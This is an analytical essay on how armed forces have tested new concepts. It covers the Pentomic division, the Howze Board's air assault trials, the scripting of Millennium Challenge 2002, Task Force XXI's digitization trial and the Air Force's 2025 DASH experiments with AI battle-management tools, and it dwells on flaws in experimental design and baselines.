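The argument that the new division would better survive an atomic attack was weaker than it looked. It would lose a fifth of its infantry if one of its five battle groups was destroyed, while an old division would lose a third if it lost one of its three regiments. But the Army had estimated in 1951 that an old division that was dug in and well spread out would lose at most about a ninth to one bomb. Later bombs could be bigger, and an enemy might use several, so losses could exceed that estimate. Still, the case for the new division depended mainly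 on whether its battle groups could fight alone, which the Desert Rock exercises had not tested.

The Army had other reasons to hurry. President Dwight Eisenhower's defense policy relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, mostly by the Air Force and Navy, and by 1957 the Army received only 22 percent of the defense budget. Gavin later said that the Army had to show it could live with nuclear weapons or "simply go out of business". The Secretary of Defense told Taylor to ask for "newfangled" equipment with public appeal. The design also came from Taylor and Gavin's experience leading airborne divisions in the Second World War, when their units often fought scattered and cut off, though never against an enemy with nuclear weapons.

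Several faults had nothing to do with radiation. The Army had removed the headquarters between the battle group and the division, so a division commander might have to direct as many as 16 subordinate units. The radios weren't good enough for that. There were also too few supply troops, so commanders took men from fighting units to help them. According to Williams, the new division cost about 35 percent more per soldier than the old one.

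The division also depended on equipment that didn't exist yet. The islands were too far apart for their weapons to cover the gaps. The airborne version had 37 helicopters, up from 10, but these were early types with little range or capacity. Missiles and nuclear weapons received more than 43 percent of the Army's research money in fiscal year 1957, while new vehicles received 4.5 percent. The Army's new armored personnel carrier hadn't reached all its units by the end of the decade.

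The Army created the Pentomic division before it had written doctrine for it. According to the Army's main field manual of 1954, atomic weapons didn't change the basic use of firepower, and the Army never issued a full new edition for the Pentomic division. Its staff college submitted a draft in 1958, but the draft was returned for complete revision. Below division level, units designed for nuclear war therefore trained mostly for conventional war. Colonel Henry Kelly complained at the time that Army doctrine always assumed an attacker would "employ tactics obviously unfavorable to himself".

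General Arthur Collins recalled that a typical exercise began with conventional fighting, and that the players fired nuclear weapons when they started to lose. In one scenario they used a 500-kiloton weapon in Germany, somewhere between Stuttgart and Munich. Collins asked how much damage it would do, and the other officers dismissed the question. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union had its own battlefield nuclear weapons, and Williams says even a single use quickly grew into a large exchange in wargames.

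In 1961 President John F. Kennedy adopted a policy of "flexible response", which gave conventional forces a larger role. The next year the Army began returning to a three-part division, now with three brigades. General Paul Freeman later said of the pentomic division it replaced, "Thank God we never had to go to war with it." Most officers had avoided criticizing the pentomic division openly while its architects were still serving, so some of this contempt is hindsight. But the complaints about command and supply are specific enough to believe.

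### The Howze Board

General Hamilton Howze also came to dislike the Pentomic division and said parts of it were "too redolent of Hollywood or Madison Avenue". In the 1950s he had written that scattered battle groups would need more supply by air. A few years later he got the chance to design a force around aircraft.

The idea had already appeared at Sage Brush, where an experimental company called Sky Cavalry combined scouts from the 82nd Airborne Division with transport helicopters. The Air Force complained that the company violated a 1952 agreement defining the Army's battle zone. The two services kept arguing about this. In *The 1962 Howze Board and Army Combat Developments*, Stockfisch (1994) calls Army aviation a continual source of tension between them.

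In April 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Army to re-examine its use of aircraft. Army Aviation reports that his memorandum named Howze and several other members of the review board. A number of them were prominent in Army aviation, so the board was hardly neutral. It worked at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, ran field trials with troops and aircraft that summer, and reported in August.

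The board recommended air assault divisions, whose helicopters would carry infantry and artillery over obstacles and give them fire support. According to Citizendium's *Tactical Mobility Requirements Board*, the board also proposed an air cavalry brigade to scout and delay the enemy, with 316 aircraft, including 144 attack helicopters.

This time the Army built one test division before it reorganized any others, an approach it used again for the digitized brigade it tested in 1997. The 11th Air Assault Division (Test) was formed on 15 February 1963 and was supposed to grow by stages, as General Edward Rowny recalled in the interview *Edward L. Rowny*. Its officers could therefore find problems in a battalion before they had to manage them in a division.

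### Air Assault II and the Air Force's objections

The division first tested its battalions in Georgia in the fall of 1963. A year later, in an exercise called Air Assault II, the whole division operated across the Carolinas against the 82nd Airborne Division. The 82nd was an established division with a reputation to defend, which made this a much better test than the exercises in Nevada, where there was no opposing force.

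Bad weather at the start of the exercise gave the division an unplanned test, but the helicopters flew after a short delay. The Army's evaluators concluded that helicopters under a ground commander's control gave light infantry a real advantage in maneuver, and they favored keeping the division. It was harder to judge whether the helicopters would survive in combat, because umpires had to decide the losses without live fire.

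Some combat evidence was already available. The Army had a team in Vietnam studying new methods, and in January 1963 Viet Cong fighters brought down five helicopters in a battle at the village of Ap Bac. The battle showed that rifles and machine guns could destroy helicopters, but not how often they would do so against a division trained to suppress their fire.

The Air Force argued that its own transport planes and fighters could provide much of the mobility and firepower the Army wanted, and that helicopters were too vulnerable. It had an interest in the outcome, because the Army was proposing to own hundreds more aircraft, but the objection was serious and the Air Force had its own tests to support it. In August 1964 Air & Space Forces Magazine described the Army's 1st Infantry Division working with fighters, reconnaissance planes and transports at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, while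 the 11th Air Assault Division was testing its methods in South Carolina.

The Army and the Air Force tested their rival concepts separately, so the Army could show that its division worked, but not that it worked better than the Air Force's alternative. With two divisions available, the Pentagon could have run a proper comparison trial by giving both the same mission, opponent and umpires.

### The first battles in Vietnam

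In July 1965 the Army turned the test division into the 1st Cavalry Division (Airmobile) and ordered it to Vietnam. Krepinevich uses this to show what experiments are for, since the Army had a new kind of division ready when it suddenly needed one for the war. The deployment tested the division much harder than the exercises in the Carolinas had.

On 14 November 1965, helicopters landed one of its battalions at a clearing called X-Ray in the Ia Drang valley, close to a much larger North Vietnamese force. The battalion held out for two days because helicopters kept bringing in reinforcements and ammunition and taking out the wounded, while artillery and aircraft struck the attackers. Seventy-nine Americans died there. On 17 November, another battalion left the area on foot, ran into North Vietnamese troops near a clearing called Albany and lost more than 150 men.

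X-Ray was good evidence that ordinary crews could use the method under fire, which the exercises had only suggested. Success there depended on plentiful artillery and air support as well as helicopters. At Albany, helicopters couldn't save a battalion whose companies were already mixed up with the enemy. North Vietnamese commanders learned to fight at very close range, where Americans had trouble using their heavy weapons. The earlier assumptions about the division mostly held, since it could reach and win a battle almost anywhere, but the last assumption, that winning battles would win the war, was wrong.

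The Marines entered the same war having emphasized larger helicopters under the central control of an air wing commander. Dougherty (1999) judges this system much more cumbersome than the Army's, in which helicopters belonged to the division that used them. The comparison is rough because the two services had different missions and fought in different places, but it suggests that control of the helicopters mattered as well as their number.

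The Army was slower to adopt the rest of the Howze Board's plan. At first it formed only one of the five proposed airmobile divisions, and it never officially tested the air cavalry brigade, according to the encyclopedia article *Howze Board*.

### Why the outcomes differed

Air assault probably succeeded where the Pentomic division failed mainly because it was easier to test. Soldiers can fly an air assault every week, see which companies arrive late and try again, but they can't rehearse a government's decision to use a second nuclear weapon. That difficulty only partly excuses the Pentomic failure, because an ordinary field exercise would have revealed the overloaded commanders and missing supply troops.

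Institutional interest affected both American cases, since the Army wanted a role in nuclear war in 1956 and aircraft in 1962. The cases differed in who could object. Taylor ran the Army and was changing its divisions, so his subordinates had little reason to press their doubts. The air assault division had to convince McNamara while the Air Force looked for its faults. Institutional interest can also work against a concept that does well, as it did in Britain, where some senior officers saw the mechanized force as a threat to the rest of the army.

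The opponent had limited influence on these decisions. The British force beat a live opponent and was still disbanded. As the opponent in the air assault tests, the 82nd Airborne made them much more believable, but it couldn't imitate an enemy willing to take heavy losses to get close. Three cases are too few to separate the opponent's effect from other causes. The Vietnam War also helped the air assault division in a way no test could have, and without it the division might have been disbanded like the British force.

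The Army could have learned a good deal about the Pentomic division without exploding an atomic bomb. Before converting its other divisions, it could have kept the 101st in the field for a month against another division, with the radios, trucks and supply troops it actually had. If commanders had lost track of their battle groups or run out of supplies, the Army would have had good reason not to convert the rest.

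## A large joint experiment: Millennium Challenge 2002

In 2002 the Pentagon set out to test a new way of running whole campaigns, and to do it more carefully than the Army had tested the Pentomic division. US Joint Forces Command, which developed shared methods for all the services, spent $250 million on an experiment called Millennium Challenge 2002. It chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who openly doubted the ideas under test, to command the enemy force. On the fourth day his forces wrecked the American fleet. The staff running the experiment returned most of the ships to the exercise, and two days later they began making Van Riper's decisions for him.

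### Rapid decisive operations

The main concept under test was "rapid decisive operations". *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing by the two generals in charge, traces the concept to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had wanted operations that took months to take weeks, and those that took a year to take months.

The method for achieving this was a second concept, effects-based operations. Planners choose an effect they want and work backward to the few actions that should produce it, rather than wearing down the enemy's forces. Major General Dean Cash, whose directorate developed the concepts, gave oil as an example. The enemy leader in the scenario depended on oil revenue, so the American side attacked the power supply to oil production and spared the rest of the infrastructure. To find such targets, the staff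 would consult an "operational net assessment", which pooled intelligence from many agencies and linked each possible action to its likely consequences for the enemy's politics, economy and armed forces.

According to *Millennium Challenge 2002*, an article by one of the command's analysts (Myers, 2002), the hypothesis was that a better headquarters, a net assessment and effects-based operations would enable the American force of 2007 to conduct rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy of 2007. The hypothesis included no baseline, so even a clean victory couldn't have shown that a headquarters using older methods would have done worse.

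The planners assumed that they could know the enemy well enough to predict his reactions, and that they could act before he made that knowledge out of date. Cash admitted that two years earlier he had imagined putting a problem into a "smart box" and getting courses of action out the other side. These assumptions concern the third and fourth links, how an opponent adapts and what success leads to, so only an enemy free to surprise the planners could test them.

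### An experiment inside an exercise

More than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations between 24 July and 15 August. Live troops, ships and aircraft fought part of the war, and the rest took place in 42 computer models that the command had linked. The command wanted to examine 11 concepts, 27 joint initiatives and 46 initiatives from individual services. The Navy ran its own experiment within the larger one. *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003) lists twelve naval initiatives and a study of how well sailors slept aboard an experimental fast ship.

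Congress had required the experiment to use both live forces and simulation. General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, said it was built around an exercise scenario because the troops' training time is precious and he didn't want to waste it.

Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the American side, Blue, with about 350 people. His headquarters joined with less than two weeks' notice, after the headquarters that had prepared for 18 months was sent to Afghanistan. Van Riper led the enemy side, Red, with 90 people. A control staff ran the scenario and decided the outcome of combat.

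Van Riper had reason to be wary. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) describes a 2001 experiment in which the control staff ruled that Blue had destroyed all 21 of Red's deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The staff assumed that future sensors would find them. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the event had supported effects-based operations. When Van Riper objected, he was promised free play the next time. Kernan repeated the promise in public on 18 July, saying, "The OPFOR [opposing force] has the ability to win here." He also said he expected some of the things being tested to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. By McCue's definition, then, the event began as a real experiment, with more than one possible outcome.

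### The attack on the fleet

Van Riper played a rogue commander who controlled the south of a Persian Gulf country. On the second day, Blue and its partners gave him until the morning of 27 July to meet eight demands. Blue's warships were already in the Gulf, and the real American government had recently announced a policy of preemption. Van Riper tried twice to open talks, failed, and decided to strike first.

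Van Riper (2002) gave his own account in a memo that August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. The Pentagon released it only in 2024, after a request that took eleven years and a review by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive (2024). In the memo, he explains how he kept his preparations off the radio. Couriers carried the most sensitive orders, and control towers signaled to aircraft with flashing lights. On 26 July about two thirds of the planes he meant to use flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue didn't react.

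Red then fired a barrage of missiles from land-based launchers, merchant ships and low-flying planes, while speedboats full of explosives charged the fleet. Zenko reports that 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper recalled that the attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

The control staff ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired Navy officer assessed the simulated hits separately and found far heavier losses. He had 30 years' experience in surface ships and had commanded a group that teaches damage control. The staff listed as fully operational several ships that he had judged destroyed or out of action. According to Van Riper, the staff set the losses by working backward from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue.

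Analysts then found a fault in the simulation that had kept some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and scored the attack again. Blue's losses fell by one ship, the cruiser Antietam. The Army could have rescored its tank and antitank figures in the same way in 1941.

### Limits on the opposing force

Red had been under tight limits from the beginning. Van Riper's memo includes these:

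| What Red could not do | Reason given | What nobody could then learn |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Blue's forces as they deployed, in the 17 days before the start | Blue couldn't revise its orders during that gap | Whether Blue could reach the Gulf unharmed |
| Have terrorists shoot down a chartered airliner carrying out the deployment | The computer that processed the deployment was short of memory | How Blue would cope with a disrupted deployment |
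| Fire ballistic missiles outside set hours, or without notice | The simulation was tied to real-world systems | How well Blue could defend against a surprise volley |
| Begin a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few people to run the simulation all night | How Blue would hold up under attack around the clock |

The night rules changed twice in the first week. Under the 29 July version, Red's ground forces still couldn't start a fight at night, but Blue's could.

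Blue was also credited with an airborne laser and other systems that the Pentagon didn't plan to field until after 2007, while Red's staff had to show in detail that each of their weapons could exist that year. Blue's ships fired 117 interceptors at ballistic missiles, but the Navy would have owned only 50 suitable ones, even if those first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from the apparent success of Blue's missile defense.

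The biggest change came on 29 July, when the exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith, started giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Live paratroopers and marines were due to land on a fixed schedule, and Blue hadn't yet cleared the way for them. The chief of staff was a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command, and Smith was his boss outside the game, according to an Army Times story quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

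That afternoon the control staff had Red's surviving air-defense radars switched on so Blue could find and bomb them. They planned to turn off by hand any that Blue missed. A message that evening described adjusting troop numbers at the landing sites to give the attackers a suitable force ratio. Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

The scripting increased after that. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to attack four islands, the control staff told Red to write a surrender for the garrisons of two. Blue also wanted to kill the Red commander but couldn't find him. From 5 August his location was scripted each day, until he died as planned on 9 August.

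### The organizers' reply

Kernan and Cash admitted much of this in September. Kernan agreed that the fleet had been sunk and said he wished he hadn't used the words "free play". In his defense, he said that live forces had imposed limits no real commander would face.

The transport planes for the landing, for instance, were available for only 36 hours. Van Riper had wanted to use chemical weapons. Kernan said that in a real war Blue would have waited for the chemicals to clear or landed somewhere else, but in the experiment there was no time to wait and there were few other training areas. This is a good argument. Chemical weapons might have delayed Blue by a few days in a war, but they would have canceled the landing in the experiment, so allowing them would have been unrealistic too.

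The simulation had also put the fleet at an unfair disadvantage. Real ships had to stay in training lanes close to the American coast, and the simulation used their positions, so the simulated fleet sat within sight of the enemy's shore. The Navy protested that it would normally fight from over the horizon. The ships' automatic defenses were partly switched off because the software had been firing them at airliners and merchant ships.

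*IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), part of an online essay about the event, reports that General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended refloating the fleet because it allowed 13 more days of experiment with people who would otherwise have sat idle. Umpires had spared the carrier Lexington for a similar reason in 1929. Restarting does not harm the evidence if the staff record the first result and still count it.

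Cash added that no opposing force is ever fully free, and that even at the National Training Center its commander has to create the conditions a visiting unit needs. This is true, but it matters when the limits are set. A limit that both sides know before they start narrows the question the experiment can answer, but adding one because Red has found a way to win changes the result. The ban on chemical weapons was added in this way, and the reason given for it changed twice. On 29 July the reason was that the weapons didn't suit the personality written for the Red commander, although Van Riper said the command's own profile had him using them if Blue invaded. On 1 August it was that Blue's response would be too secret for the exercise, and by September it was the 36 hours.

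### What both accounts support

Nobody can tell from this attack whether a real fleet would have lost nineteen ships or two, because the rescoring that saved the Antietam corrected only one fault. The fleet was still too close to shore, with some of its defenses off. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute also suggested that autumn that the result might reflect Van Riper's skill as a tactician more than the new concepts, and one attack by one commander can't rule that out.

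The evidence that Blue was surprised is much stronger. Cash said the experimenters could see the strike coming and wondered why Blue's staff couldn't, since the net assessment was supposed to warn them. Faulty missile models can't explain the surprise, because the staff had missed the preparations before any missile flew. A Blue intelligence summary had even noted that Red seemed to be practicing for planes and missiles to reach a valuable ship at the same moment. The database also described Red's couriers, but according to Van Riper, Blue kept expecting that once it had bombed his communications, he would switch to phones it could tap.

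The cause of the failure is less clear. Cash pointed out that Bell, unlike his staff, had sensed the attack coming, apparently from talking constantly with other commanders over the new network. Cash also partly blamed old planning procedures that nobody had adapted to the new tools. With so little time to prepare, the staff may not have met Kass's first requirement, that the unit actually uses the new capability. Whatever the cause, the net assessment as it existed in 2002 did not provide the knowledge that the rest of the concept depended on.

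Both accounts describe a second failure. Blue bombed a store of chemical weapons, which would have spread the contents and killed civilians. The control staff ruled that there were no casualties, but Cash and Van Riper both faulted the net assessment for not showing what the strike would do.

Blue's later victories are very weak evidence, and some had already been used to support other claims. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the general commanding Blue's air forces credited the F/A-22 fighter and the B-2 bomber with breaching Red's air defenses. He may have been counting radars that the control staff had ordered Red to switch on. Bell praised a planned special-operations raid as proof that the net assessment could replace large forces. According to Van Riper, the control staff had given Blue the intelligence for that raid, and somebody later added it to the database.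 In September, Cash described to reporters what sounds like the same raid.

Some of the equipment did well, and Van Riper's memo doesn't contradict this, since he wrote that his side couldn't observe the technical initiatives. Bell used a $500,000 communications system aboard a transport plane to plan the landing with more than 400 planners and commanders, and he lost contact for only about 15 minutes while changing to a ship. This is decent evidence for the first link, that the system works, and getting it didn't require an enemy free to choose its own actions.

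### From experiment to doctrine and back

Kernan's first assessment was more cautious than the publicity. He sent forward two of the four main concepts: a permanent core staff for joint headquarters and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. He said that effects-based operations needed more work and that the tools for the net assessment didn't exist yet, but he predicted that effects-based operations would become the nation's doctrine. That winter, Myers wrote that the force could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the desired scale, and in the same article he called for applying the experiment's ideas to doctrine.

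Joint Forces Command's final report ran to 752 pages and stayed out of public view for years. Its opening summary, available from the Hoover Institution, describes the event as the most extensive and realistic assessment of the concepts so far. Later in the report, however, the command agreed with Van Riper's central complaint. As Zenko found, it acknowledged that "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", which guaranteed Blue's victory. It also conceded that the rule changes had caused confusion and might have helped Blue.

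The concepts spread anyway to NATO and many partner countries, which took up the vocabulary of effects, and Israel's army used a version against Hezbollah in 2006. In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of Joint Forces Command, banned effects-based operations, the net assessment and a related method from the command's training and doctrine work. His *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* argued that they required unattainable knowledge of the enemy and promised a level of predictability that is impossible in war. He kept some pieces, such as the analysis of key points in a power grid or a railway. He called these closed systems because planners can measure what a strike does to them.

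Mattis wrote that if the command had made one mistake, it was that it "fast-tracked" some concepts and let them gain influence before history, experiments or current operations had proved them. His main evidence came from war, especially Israel's poor performance in 2006, which he granted had several causes. He mentioned "mediocre results" in exercises and experiments, but did not name Millennium Challenge. The failure of the net assessment in July 2002, six years before Mattis wrote, had been a warning about the same weakness and involved no real casualties.

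Supporters of the concept disputed his decision. According to *The Assault on EBO* in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, Joint Forces Command had added the net assessment to an Air Force idea over the Air Force's objections, and advocates of ground forces had long wanted to be rid of the concept. This defense has some merit. The experiment tested the command's version, so its failures count mostly against the claim to know and predict a whole society, and much less against careful targeting from the air. In *Small Wars Journal*, Van Riper welcomed the ban.

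### Separating training from testing

Most of these problems arose because the event was both a training exercise and a test. The paratroopers had to jump on the day their planes were available, but the test required that Red be able to stop them. These aims conflicted once Red stopped losing, which was just when the experiment had produced an interesting result. Once the schedule guaranteed the landing, it could demonstrate the concept but no longer test it.

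The remedy is to hold training and concept tests as separate events, or at least in separate phases. The simplest way is to fight the free-play campaign first, with real staffs and simulated forces, and without a predetermined outcome. Kernan said he would prefer to do much of this work in simulation, because the staff can stop, reset and rerun the scenario without wasting the troops' time. The live landing can follow as a training exercise that everyone knows is scripted.

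If organizers have to fit everything into one event for financial or political reasons, they can announce beforehand when free play will stop. At that point they freeze the results, restore the losses and use the remaining days for training. Nothing that happens afterward counts for or against the concept. Millennium Challenge nearly had this structure by accident, with five days of limited free play followed by two and a half weeks of increasing control. But the organizers hadn't announced the break in advance, so people could keep citing results from the second part.

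The control staff will still have to step in sometimes during free play, if only because software fails. When they do, they should record what they changed, why, and which conclusions the change rules out. Someone without a stake in the result should keep this log. Van Riper's memo is a fair model, since he ended most entries by judging how badly the limit would damage the assessment, from minimal to very significant. Van Riper, the losing commander, is the only person known to have kept such a record in 2002. According to Zenko, he handed out six copies and never heard back.

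Holding experiments and exercises separately costs more, and there is a reasonable case for combining them. The Defense Science Board (2003), a panel of outside advisers that reviewed the experiment for the Pentagon, recommended combining experiments with the regional commands' large exercises, where real commanders and staffs are already assembled. This works for questions that don't depend on who wins, such as whether a general can run a headquarters from a plane. The Navy's Fleet Problems also mixed training with testing, but another admiral could try again the next year. Joint Forces Command had spent two years and $250 million on a single campaign, which made it very hard to let Red end it in the first week.

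## Comparison trials: units and staffs with and without digital tools and AI

Joint Forces Command had nothing to compare its new headquarters with in 2002. In a comparison trial, one group does a job with the new tool and another does the same job without it. The main difficulty is making sure the tool is the only important difference between the groups. The US Army attempted this in 1997 with a heavily computerized brigade, and the US Air Force has been attempting it since 2025 with AI planning tools.

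### Task Force XXI

In the mid-1990s the Army planned to "digitize" its forces by linking vehicles and headquarters in a "tactical internet", so that crews could see friendly units and known enemies on a screen. In March 1997 it sent a digitized brigade of the 4th Infantry Division, Task Force XXI, to the National Training Center to fight the resident opposing force. The Associated Press (1997) reported 6,000 soldiers, 900 digitized vehicles and a cost of $750 million for the computers so far.

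The two sides there fire lasers at each other instead of live shells. Each gun and missile launcher carries a laser that sends a coded pulse of invisible light when its crew fires, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles detect it. The code identifies the type of weapon, so a rifle can't destroy a tank. If the weapon could destroy the target, a small computer on the target compares a random number with a stored probability to decide between a kill and a near miss. A "destroyed" vehicle flashes a light and can no longer fire its laser. Artillery doesn't need a line of sight, so the 1997 version of the system simulated it by radio, broadcasting where a barrage was landing so that each vehicle's equipment could check whether the vehicle was there.

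This laser system is a big improvement on the umpires' flags of 1941. Its sensors respond to friendly and enemy lasers alike, so it also detects friendly fire. But people still had to choose the stored probabilities, and a bush can block the laser where a real shell would have gone straight through.

According to Strayer, the Army hypothesized that a brigade with modern information tools and connections across all its functions would become more lethal, survive better and operate at a faster tempo. The Army had run exercises without the digital equipment as a baseline.

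The Pentagon's operational test office found "no increase in lethality, survivability or Optempo" (the speed of operations) that it could attribute to digitization. It also found that the computers malfunctioned constantly and that dozens of contractors had to live with the troops to keep the machines running. According to Microwave Journal's *Preliminary Observations Find Army's Digital Force Wanting*, retired officers who observed the exercise for the office thought the brigade had trained too little. The explanations they heard included unreliable equipment and too many new devices at once; the Army had originally signed up more than 90 devices.

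A sergeant speaking for the division told the Associated Press that the critics had missed the point: "This was an experiment, not a pass/fail situation." He was partly right, since finding out which prototypes break is a good use of an early trial. But an experiment can still produce evidence against an idea, and the Army had predicted three measurable improvements. Its planners had also conceded in advance that they couldn't isolate any single device's contribution to the brigade's performance.

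General William Hartzog, who headed the Army's training and doctrine command, said that about 85 percent of the prototypes had performed to requirements. That doesn't contradict the test office, because a brigade whose devices all work as designed can still fight no better if its crews haven't mastered them or the enemy has adapted.

The Army's own test command, which is separate from the Pentagon office, wrote recommendations for improving individual technologies. Strayer surveyed the program offices and the users' representatives, who reported that they had fully or mostly implemented 52 percent of these recommendations. So the exercise did influence equipment, but the figure is self-reported and doesn't measure whether digitization made the brigade better at fighting. Strayer also lists "marketing and exposure" among the benefits of taking part.

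The Pentagon meanwhile sped up the program and planned to field the first digital division in 2000. *Improving the Analytic Contribution of Advanced Warfighting Experiments* (Vye, Bankes and Lucas, 1998) proposed tying each experiment explicitly to the decision it was supposed to inform. For Task Force XXI, that could have meant agreeing before March on a result that would slow the program.

### Thirty-two friendly-fire kills

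The digitized brigade had 32 friendly-fire "killings" in the exercise, although better knowledge of where everyone was should have reduced such mistakes. The three previous exercises had produced 28 in total, or about 9.3 each, so the brigade had 3.4 times the average.

If all four exercises had been equally dangerous and the 60 killings had happened independently of each other, each killing would have had a one-in-four chance of falling in the March exercise. The expected number for March would then have been 15, with a standard deviation of √(60 × ¼ × ¾), or about 3.4. The actual number was five standard deviations higher, which practically rules out this kind of bad luck as the explanation.

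But friendly-fire killings aren't independent. A company that mistakes its neighbor for the enemy can "kill" half a dozen vehicles in a few minutes. We therefore need to know how much the totals normally vary between exercises, which the sum of 28 doesn't show. The rows below show three invented ways of reaching 28. The last column gives the chance that a fourth, ordinary exercise would reach 32 or more, if results follow a bell curve.

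| Killings in the three earlier exercises | Standard deviation | Chance of 32 or more in a fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 10 | 0.6 | less than 0.1% |
| 4, 6, 18 | 7.6 | about 6% |
| 1, 3, 24 | 12.7 | about 13% |

With only three earlier results, the same total can make 32 look either astonishing or merely unlucky.

A brigade that fights twice as many battles, or more of them at night, will probably shoot more of its own vehicles, so the fair measure is friendly-fire kills per battle or per shot fired. Even an increase in that rate might not be caused by the screens. It could be caused by the training problems the retired officers complained about.

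A matched baseline would have dealt with much of this. The Army could have sent a second brigade from the same division without the digital equipment, given it the same preparation time, and had it fight the same missions against the same opponent. Or one brigade could have fought some missions with the equipment turned on and others with it off, in a counterbalanced order.

The single run still supports several conclusions. Observers can see without a baseline that computers are breaking down or that the unit can't operate without contractors. The run is also fair evidence against a very large benefit, because a brigade that had become twice as lethal would probably have looked different from an ordinary one. It is poor evidence against a modest benefit of, say, 10 percent, which variation between brigades could easily hide. Microwave Journal noted that earlier digitized forces had also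 suffered higher rates of friendly fire than usual. That may be the most useful detail on friendly fire, because a pattern across several units is more convincing than one bad total.

### Statistics in place of a control group

The Army had sent two smaller digital units to the training center before Task Force XXI. The second, in 1994, lost as many vehicles per enemy vehicle destroyed as ordinary units did, and in some battles it lost more. Troutman, an Army major, objected in the 1996 monograph *Information Systems and the Heavy Force* that this comparison ignored differences in training, terrain and mission, and tried to correct for some of them afterward.

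Troutman borrowed a formula that economists use for factories:

kills per hour = A × X₁^b₁ × X₂^b₂ × …

Each X is a factor that might affect the result, such as the type of mission, the number of vehicles on each side, the unit's training or the presence of digital equipment. Each b measures how strongly that factor matters. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so an ordinary regression can estimate the b values from past battles. Using data from six exercises, Troutman found that digital units destroyed enemy vehicles faster with direct fire. The benefit was statistically significant but small, and he estimated that it was worth less than one extra tank.

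He also found signs of better coordination with artillery. When defending, digital units made 9 percent of their kills with artillery, compared with 3 percent for the others. In one attack the share reached 47 percent, compared with an average of 4 percent. But the digital unit destroyed fewer vehicles in total in both its attacks, and artillery's share can rise because the tanks are destroying fewer vehicles.

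This was a reasonable use of the data, but regression can adjust only for recorded factors. With just two digital units in the sample, the estimated effect of being digital also includes the effect of anything else those two units had in common, such as extra attention from senior officers. Troutman argued that they still lost to the opposing force because a unit needs basic tactical skill before digital equipment helps much.

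### The DASH experiments

The Air Force's current trials are much smaller and easier to repeat. Each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, focuses on one narrow part of battle management (directing aircraft and other forces during a fight). Software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building AI tools for it, and military battle managers then try the tools in a simulation.

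The first sprint, in the spring of 2025, had a proper baseline phase. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews worked through a scenario unaided, then faced similar scenarios with the tools. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions with about the same error rate as the humans. But the unaided phase also gave the crews practice before they got the tools, the same flaw as in Kass's example of the worthless sensors. Practice alone is unlikely to make a crew seven times faster, but it could account for some of the gain.

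In the second sprint, that July, the task was to choose the best weapon for a given target. A general on the project told reporters that human staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the tools were 400 times as fast per plan. The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave a figure of sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The difference suggests that the two officers were measuring different things. Writing plans also takes up only part of the time a headquarters needs to reach a decision.

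Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a commander would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. The tools ranked their suggestions, and in practice people would look only at the top few, so a trial should score those.

The officials also described the quality differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the tools were as accurate as humans, and that fixing a single algorithm would have raised one tool's validity from 70 percent to more than 90. The general said that some of the AI's plans weren't viable because of subtle errors, like choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Both statements can be true if the human plans had as many faults, but subtle errors are harder for a tired crew to catch.

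The most impressive result came from the third sprint, in September 2025, where the task was to write complete courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, the best tool produced each plan in under a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were viable and tactically valid. The human crews took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were valid.

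Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) why the comparison overstates the software's advantage. The organizers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone got about 20 pages of background, which the best tools retained but people forgot under stress. The scenario was new to the tools too, but the company behind the winning one had reformatted the data and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could process them.

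The headline figure also compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The best human crew presumably scored higher than 48 percent, and the average tool lower than 97 percent. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added it by hand through written notices of, for example, closed airfields. The event was therefore a weak test for the kind of error the general had described in the second sprint's plans. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

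Even with these caveats, a tool that gets nearly everything right in under a minute on an unfamiliar problem is very useful if the grading was sound. But the Air Force graded the plans itself, and it hasn't explained in its accounts what made a plan "viable" or whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine.

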